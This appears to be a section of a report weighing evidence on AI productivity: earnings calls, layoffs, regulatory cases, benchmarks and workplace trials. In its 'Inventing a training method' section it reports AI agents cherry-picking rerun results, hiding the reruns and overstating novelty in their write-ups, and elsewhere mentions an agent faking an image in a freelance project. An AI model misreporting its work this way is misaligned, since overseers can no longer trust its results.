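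Many people kept quoting the old number without the new one. In May 2026 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey used it in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* to argue that checking AI's output can use up the time saved. Frey's argument doesn't depend on this one trial, but he refers simply to "frontier AI tools", and the tools tested were by then a year old. On 24 July 2026 the Chinese portal Sina ran the result as news under a headline saying that writing code with AI cuts developers' efficiency by 19%. An earlier post on Bucknell University's website, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, shows one reason the number spread so well. Its writer wanted the paper to appear in everybody's news feed, especially those of chief executives who hoped to cut staff because of AI hype.

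Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, when METR had called the data unreliable. Michels and colleagues wrote in their review that the follow-up left the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged", an error that seems to come from a minus sign. METR reports changes in time, so −18% means less time, while the review lists the earlier slowdown as −19%. The earlier estimate means programmers worked 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it, and the follow-up estimate means 1.22 times as fast.

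### What firms tell investors

Companies listed on US stock markets usually hold quarterly calls with investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 call transcripts from 5,198 firms between 2000 and 2025. The researchers pulled out sentences with words such as "efficiency", and a small language model sorted them by whether they concerned AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, present or future.

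AI's share of the sentences about productivity on earnings calls grew from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% three years later, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. About 95% of the AI sentences referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. The share of AI sentences about future gains was no lower in 2025 than in 2023, although firms had had two more years to find gains to report. The researchers gave no error rate for the language model that classified the sentences, but a few misread sentences would not explain a gap of about 20 points.

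A study of earnings-call transcripts presented its findings alongside a national statistic, US total factor productivity growth, which is the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. It was only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, after adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Within days of the study's release, Goryachev (2026), in *The Fed Just Fact-Checked Every AI Earnings Call. The Results Aren't Good*, attributed the 0.07% to the firms on the calls and called it a quarterly rate. The figure covers the whole economy over a year and was not calculated from the transcripts.

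Firms' optimism about AI can be checked against their spending. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) used earnings calls to identify firms that were positive about AI, and found that by 2025 their investment was growing much faster than that of other public firms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, quotes Kalyani as explaining, "We trust what people do, not what they say". Kalyani's team had not found this link between optimism and investment when it first looked in 2024.

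This is good evidence that the executives mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since firms have sincerely invested in plenty of things that did not pay off. The growth in capital spending and research also came entirely from the largest AI-positive companies, and the biggest spenders were technology firms building AI infrastructure. Those firms are betting that other companies will buy AI services, which is little evidence that the buyers benefit. Their spending looks a lot like the process van Lente described, in which a promise brings in the money needed to attempt it.

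### Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies that cut jobs have a reason to cite AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than weak demand. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced job cuts in the US, found that employers cited AI for 54,836 of about 1.2 million cuts in 2025, or 4.5%. Challenger records the reasons employers give but does not test them. Some employers may also avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, so the true number could be higher or lower. Payroll records, covered in a later section, are a better guide to employment.

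In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a memo that stressed how AI was transforming business. But within a week its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Since March 2025 New York State has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box on the official form if automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no company had ticked it.

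Both enthusiasts and sceptics about AI cite the case of Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again, as Michels and colleagues recount. Klarna kept the assistant, although sceptics now describe the case as an AI replacement that failed. Late in 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, but neither this figure nor the earlier one has been independently checked.

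### When a false claim is illegal

US law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a rule enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited tests in which the tool was right 53% of the time on general text, which is close to chance. The model's developers had trained it to classify academic writing, so the advertised figure had been applied beyond its original sample. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer.

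DoNotPay was one of five cases that the FTC announced together in September 2024. In December 2025, the FTC reversed one of the five, an order against the writing tool Rytr. That case concerned fake reviews that customers could write with the tool, so the reversal didn't loosen the rule on advertising claims.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has brought cases over "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much AI a company uses. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. A year later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero,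 and contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

These cases involved fairly small companies and specific statements about the present that an investigator could test. Even a hostile regulator would struggle to challenge Google's 75%, because it may well be accurate under whatever definition Google uses. Forecasts are even harder to sue over, because a 1995 law protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that carry adequate warnings. The SEC can still sue, but it would have to show that the executive had no honest or reasonable basis for the forecast. It is therefore hard to bring a case over most of the 95% of executives' statements to investors about AI and productivity that are in the future tense.

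## Benchmarks and samples of paid work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its scores are much easier to check than an executive's forecast, since an outsider who has the tasks can test the same model again. The scores mislead when people treat them as measures of how well a model can do a job. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model of that name had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI also wrote that the model handled "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". The FrontierMath score is no evidence for that claim, because few professionals mainly solve mathematics problems that have one checkable answer.

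### From a coding score to a claim about programmers

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, contains 500 problems that people reported in open-source software and programmers later fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Software then runs the tests that failed on the old code, which must now pass, and the tests that passed before, which must still pass.

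In early 2025 the best models solved at most about half of these problems. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 93.9%, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026) in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Epoch had estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were wrong, ambiguous or impossible, so most of the roughly 30 that Mythos Preview failed may be flawed.

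This result doesn't mean that AI can do 94% of a programmer's work, because somebody had already found each problem, described it and shown that a fix existed. On the other hand, the model had no colleagues to consult, which can lower its score. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that open-source programmers wrote these problem descriptions for one another, often during long discussions, and that some of the tests are too strict because they were meant to check one particular fix. AI companies also train their models on tasks like those in popular benchmarks, which The Decoder gives as a reason why companies solve new benchmarks so quickly.

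Clark argues that SWE-bench is a reliable proxy for coding ability because most people he meets at leading AI labs now code entirely through AI. Programmers' work did change as scores rose. But his evidence is about whether people or AI write the code, and the people he meets are far from typical programmers. SWE-bench scores are good evidence of which model codes better, but they are a poor guide to how much of a programmer's job either model could take over.

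METR compared the benchmark's automatic grading with the judgment of project maintainers. In a study published in March 2026, four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although all 47 had been added to the real projects. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%.

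Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not fix the problem.

Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, so METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study doesn't show how many changes from current models the maintainers would accept. METR also found some signs that the gap was widening over time, but they were weaker when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

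### GDPval

OpenAI designed the *GDPval* benchmark to be closer to paid work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 well-paid occupations in which people work mostly on computers, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each has a request, usually some files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. For the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, the median time a professional needed was five hours.

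To grade a model, another professional in the same occupation compared its work with the human's, without being told which was which, and judged one better or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style. Two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts judged as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI published these results even though a competitor's model came first, which counts in the test's favour.

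Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time the models could save. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional, but somebody has to check the result and do the task again if it isn't good enough. If $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time for checking, $H$ the professional's time and $w$ the share of results that pass, the average time per task is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

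| Model | Share that pass ($w$) | Speed if nobody checks | Speed with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

Going by these figures, checking took about 27% as long as doing the task. For GPT-5, the model's time adds 1% and redoing the failed tasks adds 61%, for a total of 89% of the original time, or 1.12 times as fast. A model has to pass about 28% of the time before it saves any time, and GPT-4o passed less often than that. Even a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if people kept checking everything.

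The formula understates how useful the tool is, because a professional can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the harm from disastrous errors, which makes the tool look better than it is. When OpenAI asked experts to re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they marked about 3% of its products as catastrophic, meaning dangerous or harmful in real use.

GDPval's requests also contain everything the worker needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Most requests at work are probably closer to the shortened versions.

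According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI did not report a GDPval score for Astra, which it had described as having unmatched judgment in professional work.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built it mostly by buying past work from people on the freelance site Upwork. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans, games and data analysis. Each has the client's brief, the files that came with it and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

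Three people compare each AI product with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share that passes is the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Nearly 18% of the AI products included corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. In one typical failure, the AI produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

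The best score rose from six projects to 51 in about a year. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By autumn 2026 Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, listed Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.83%, and Fable 5.1 third with 17.92%.

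For the July tests, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it passed or the money ran out. These changes make the test fairer to the models, but the rise from 2.5% reflects better support as well as better models.

The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. About one in six of Fable 5's projects was acceptable, so if it had always spent its full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950. The freelancers charged $633 on average. The real cost was lower than $950 because the Center set the budget so that few projects would use it up. A client would also have to check the projects to find the acceptable ones.

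The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, which would have made the test much cheaper. It adjusted the agent until its verdicts matched the human ones on earlier models, then used it on two new models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. Catching this requires opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI agents still do badly. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automatic score may be good enough to show which model is better even when it is far off on how good each one is.

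### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 2% on the other

In two 2025 tests of GPT-5, experts judged 39% of its GDPval products at least as good as the professional's, but only 1.7% of its freelance projects passed. Reporters and executives can therefore cite credible results for very different views of AI and jobs.

Different grading standards explain little of this gap. When the experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's on GDPval, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest usable or better than the human's. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, this suggests that about 18% of its GDPval work was unfit for use. On the Remote Labor Index, a reasonable client would have rejected 98% of its work.

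The kind of work matters much more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models are good at producing. Many Remote Labor Index projects need graphical software and a worker who can see what is wrong with the result. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their work visually and correct it. The agents' few successes were mostly in writing, audio editing, image generation and code for simple interactive charts.

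The freelance projects were longer, but their length may not explain the difference in results. Models did best on GDPval tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but their success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. They failed at some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music, yet finished some digital art that would take hours by hand.

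Both benchmarks leave out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, which probably makes AI look better than it would in a whole job. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out jobs that a judge can't easily assess in a web browser, such as back-end programming, where AI is unusually strong. Neither percentage is a share of jobs or working hours. GDPval is the better guide to office documents with a complete brief, and the Remote Labor Index is the better guide to unsupervised creative and technical commissions. Both can also understate how useful AI is, because a designer who hands over half of a project gains something even if the AI could never finish it alone.

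### Inventing a training method

AI companies are trying to build systems that do AI research, and one that did it well would matter far more than one that draws floor plans. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a complete research project, which was to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

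Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for Sol's method slowing training. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. But they had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their own records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even with a useless method, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also described their methods as newer than they were. A company that relied on such reports would have to check every result, which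 would use up much of the time the agents saved.

The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest of all with a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. The agents therefore had trouble with more than coming up with the idea.

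Epoch's test is harder than it sounds because it compared the agents with a human project that had already succeeded. Most human researchers who set out to invent a training method on a fixed budget don't match a good published one either. The fairest comparison would be with several human teams doing the same task at the same cost, which would be very expensive.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the models could not already know the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both pieces of research. This method is better than sending AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewing is erratic and nobody learns how many AI papers reviewers turned down first. But two questions are a small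 sample, and researchers may be hard to please about their own subject.

Neither study shows that AI contributes little to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Both studies' findings are compatible with this estimate, because an agent that can build and run experiments will speed up a lab even if people still have to choose the experiments and decide whether to believe the results.

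### When models saturate a benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation is evidence of ability. A model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 can do mathematics that very few people can do, and arguments based on the low scores of 2025 are out of date. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

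A near-perfect benchmark score does not show that a model will do equally well in a different setting. OpenAI's announcement of Astra highlighted its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded that score with one software setup and 62.7% with its standard one. Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent test, Astra scored 61 on a general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

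Test makers respond to saturation with harder tests, which bring the scores back down. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced one such test, *GDPx*, in November, and the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The 12% does not measure AI's share of these fields, just as 98% on FrontierMath does not mean that mathematicians are nearly redundant, because the designers decide how hard to make a test.

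Employers can get a more useful answer by testing AI on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standards they expect of people. In an earlier trial, one of Epoch's researchers found that AI failed every task. This time Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. That is a large improvement, but a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs someone who can identify what is missing.

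## Trials of AI assistance at work

Trials of AI assistance test people working with an AI system, whereas most benchmarks test the system alone. The best-known trials took place in 2022 and 2023 with models that are now several generations old, so they no longer describe what AI can do, although people still quote them as if they were about current tools. They are more useful for showing how an effect changes between a short experiment and an ordinary working week.

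### Three early experiments

Peng and colleagues reported that programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time on a single task in a trial in May and June 2022. They hired 95 freelancers through Upwork, gave a random half Copilot, and asked everyone to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. It only had to read a line of text and return the right reply, without handling real network traffic. Participants were finished when their program passed 12 automatic tests. Their pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

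Thirty-five people in each group finished the task, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%, so the effect was probably large, but its size is very uncertain. The task was advertised as taking about an hour at most, and the freelancers without Copilot evidently found it harder than expected. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

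In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested how ChatGPT affected writing tasks in January and February 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They asked 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and data analysts, to write two short pieces each, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second piece. The others averaged 27 minutes, and the ChatGPT group averaged 11 minutes less, a 40% reduction. Based on the spread in people's times, the interval for the time saved is roughly 8 to 14 minutes. Graders who did not know which group wrote each text rated the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

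Most of these participants added very little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third reported handing in its first answer unchanged, and those who edited it spent about three minutes doing so. Their grades were no better than those for raw ChatGPT output. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well GPT-3.5 could write generic business text, rather than how well people work with it.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested the April 2023 version of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked through up to 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 reached the last task about 25% sooner (interval roughly 21% to 29%) and completed 12% more tasks than those without it. Graders rated their answers 32% higher on average.

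The researchers gave the other consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands could grow most. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also trained to use it. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance, but the overall shortfall of 19 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 11 to 28, is too large for that. Dell'Acqua and colleagues understate this shortfall as "19% less likely", since a fall from 84.5% to about 65% is a relative drop of nearly a quarter.

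The consultants with GPT-4 also finished this case sooner, and graders found their recommendations more coherent than those of the consultants without it. A client reading them would have had no sign that more of them were wrong. Because the researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, the result doesn't show how often AI makes skilled people's work worse, but it does show that they can fail to notice when this happens, even in their own field.

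### Trials inside companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Each trial's estimate was imprecise on its own, and results varied between companies. The developers used a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5, according to InfoQ (2024).

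According to Demirer, as reported by MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran these trials, and the academics analysed the data. Peng (2024) entered the trials in a registry of economic trials in October 2024, about 17 months after they ended. That was too late to stop researchers from picking the most flattering outcome afterwards, which is what registering a trial in advance does. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result from a separate randomised trial, in which Google's own developers were about 21% faster with AI.

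The best-known study outside programming, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), used a staged roll-out instead of random assignment. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a business software firm. The firm gave them, at different times, a tool based on GPT-3 that monitored each chat and suggested replies, so the researchers could compare agents who already had the tool with agents still waiting for it. This comparison works well unless the firm started with teams that were about to improve anyway.

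Access to the AI tool raised the number of problems customer-support agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Agents spent less time on each chat, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of them. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a graded press release, because the firm recorded whether agents solved real customers' problems.

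*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), the broadest trial, found the least change. It covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly given Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the second half of the six-month trial, the 80% of that group who used the tool spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The trial found no change in the number or mix of tasks workers did.

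An earlier calculation from the same trial gave a saving of 3.6 hours a week, out of nearly 12 hours of email. This figure is higher because it counts only regular users. The average saving across everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, was 1.3 hours, with an interval of about 0.9 to 1.7. Researchers calculate the saving per user by dividing the overall effect by the share of people they count as users, so a stricter definition of a user gives a larger figure. The 1.3-hour average, about 3% of a 40-hour week, is the relevant figure for a firm deciding whether to buy licences for everybody.

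Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", defined as blocks of at least half an hour during the working day without any activity in Outlook. This gain is weak evidence of better work, because it follows almost automatically from spending less time in Outlook and the trial did not measure what people did in those hours.

According to the researchers, email changed and meetings did not because people can reorganise their own inbox without asking anyone, while shorter or fewer meetings need agreement from colleagues, few of whom had the tool. Even in the teams with the most licences, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average. The companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that meeting time rose significantly in as many firms as it fell. The trial can't show what would happen if a whole firm adopted the tool and changed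 its routines.

### Pooling the programming studies

In May 2026, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, leaving out any that relied on self-reports. They converted each result to a common unit, Hedges' $g$, because some studies measured minutes and others counted commits. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, with a small correction for sample size.

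The pooled effect was $g=0.33$, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. An effect of that size means the average programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of programmers without it. But results varied very widely between studies, and by the usual measure 99% of that variation was not due to chance. Given this spread, another similar study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.4, so the average is not much use for predicting the effect in one company.

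The setting mattered most:

| Setting | Studies | Pooled effect ($g$) | Share of unassisted programmers whom the average assisted one beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 | 50% |

Only the laboratory effect was clearly different from zero. Setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. Neither assigning AI at random nor comparing people with themselves instead of with others made a significant difference, but 16 estimates are too few to rule out such differences.

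The risk of bias may matter more than Maier and colleagues suggest. The studies they rated as less prone to bias had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. All seven laboratory studies received the "high risk" rating, so the analysis can't separate the effect of working in a laboratory from that of weak methods.

Expressing results as $g$ also exaggerates the gap between laboratory and company results. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, the standard deviation of people's times was about half the average, so a 25% improvement would be a $g$ of about 0.46. In the Microsoft trial, the number of email conversations a worker answered each week had a standard deviation slightly larger than its average, so the same improvement would be a $g$ of 0.24. Counts of real work often vary this much between people. Some of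 the difference between 0.73 and 0.19 may therefore come from dividing by a larger standard deviation, but this cannot explain the open-source result, which was almost exactly zero.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

An experiment needs tasks that strangers can understand quickly and finish in one sitting, and those tasks also suit a language model best. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their assignments fitted into short prompts and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. When they surveyed participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked such knowledge.

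Programmers in a laboratory usually write new code, while developers at work spend much of their time changing code that other people wrote years ago. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, which they think would explain most of the disagreement between studies. METR's finding that experienced programmers were slower with AI on projects they knew well fits this idea. No study in their review was designed to test it, though it would not be very hard to have the same programmers do comparable tasks on both kinds of code.

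The incentives also differ from those in an ordinary job. Peng and colleagues paid more for speed, and Noy and Zhang paid bonuses for grades, so participants had good reason to hand in an acceptable answer and stop. An employee who finishes early may get more work or fill the time.

The work produced in the laboratory trials was also never used. Nobody ran the toy server or sent out the press releases, so nobody had to deal with mistakes in them later. The company trials only partly avoid this problem. A pull request is real work, but the number of pull requests doesn't show whether anyone benefited from them, and Demirer's later study of GitHub records found much larger increases in code than in finished releases.

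The effect shrinks in field trials partly because they measure a developer's whole week. Completing 26% more tasks is the same as spending about 21% less time on each. A tool that cuts coding time by 55.8% would produce that result if the coding it helps with filled 37% of the week and the developer spent all the saved time on more tasks. That share is quite plausible, so Peng's 55.8% and Cui's 26% may be the same effect measured over different amounts of work.

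Trials can also understate the effect of AI when people in the comparison group use it too. Most workers in the Microsoft trial could use other AI tools such as ChatGPT whether or not they had Copilot, so the trial measured what Copilot added to whatever people were already using. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 10 to 20% of the group without access used ChatGPT anyway. As fewer people work without AI, trials will understate its total effect by more.

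### Newer trials, novices and experts

Trials published in 2025 and 2026 have tested somewhat newer tools and more kinds of work. One compared legal work with and without two tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), both improved the quality of work on most tasks and raised quality points per minute by 34% to 140%, depending on the tool and the task. That measure combines speed and quality, so faster work can raise it a lot even if quality hardly improves.

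*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. The weakest fifth of agents responded about 12% faster when they used AI, with an interval of roughly 5% to 19%. The strongest fifth were about 9% slower, and the share of their customers who made contact again within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. The slowdown came in the stages of carrying out and confirming a proposed solution.

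*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises two more trials. In a design experiment by Hou and colleagues, using AI for brainstorming made everyone's work more creative, but using it to carry out the design helped only novices. Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers AI for three months and then tested them without it. The lawyers' drafting improved while they had the AI.

Most of this evidence points to larger gains for less skilled people:

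| Work | Less skilled or experienced | Most skilled or experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 30% more problems solved per hour | Small gain in speed, slightly lower quality |
| Customer support at Alibaba (*Generative AI in Action*) | Faster | Slower, with more repeat contacts |
| Business writing (Noy and Zhang) | Faster, with higher grades | Faster, with the same grades |
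| Carrying out a design (Hou and colleagues) | More creative | Slower and no more creative |
| Later legal work without AI (Autor and colleagues) | No average gain | Better than lawyers who had never had AI |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones when they used the support tool, and suggest that it passed on the best agents' habits. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. In the writing experiment, people's grades on the first piece predicted their grades on the second much less well if they had used ChatGPT, because many of them handed in nearly the same text as each other.

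Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that the weaker half of their consultants improved most on the shoe tasks. They compared the consultants who got GPT-4 with their own earlier performance. People who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway, so part of that difference is probably not due to AI. The gains of the weaker support agents are more convincing because the researchers could compare them with similar agents who did not yet have the tool.

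AI does not always help weaker performers most. In a study of small business owners in Kenya, cited by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones did worse. A suggested reply to a customer can often be sent unchanged, but the value of business advice depends on the owner's judgement about which parts to follow. AI probably narrows the gap between novices and experts when they can use its output immediately, and may widen it when they have to choose which parts to use.

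The evidence is mixed on whether novices learn from working with AI. Support agents who had worked with the tool stayed more productive than before even when it broke down, which suggests that they had learned from it. The Decoder reports that in a trial by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, 52 developers learned a new programming library, and those with AI were only marginally faster and scored 17% lower on a test of what they had learned. The developers who had asked AI for explanations still learned the library, but they had chosen that approach themselves and may have been keener to learn. Among Autor's junior lawyers, more did very well and more did badly after AI training, which the average did not show.

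Maier and colleagues found similar results for students learning to program. Students who had studied with AI scored much higher when they could use it in the exam ($g=0.76$) but no higher when they couldn't ($g=-0.06$). A trial that measures output only while people are using the tool can't show whether they would also do better without it.

### Do trials understate current tools?

The strongest objection to these trials is that their results are out of date by the time they are published. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' article, published in 2026, tests GPT-4 from the spring of 2023. Cui's trials ended in May 2023. Copilot then suggested the next few lines of code, whereas a current agent can take a description of a problem, make changes across a whole project and run the tests. The Decoder raises this objection to the best-known trials, and METR's own later data pointed towards a speed-up.

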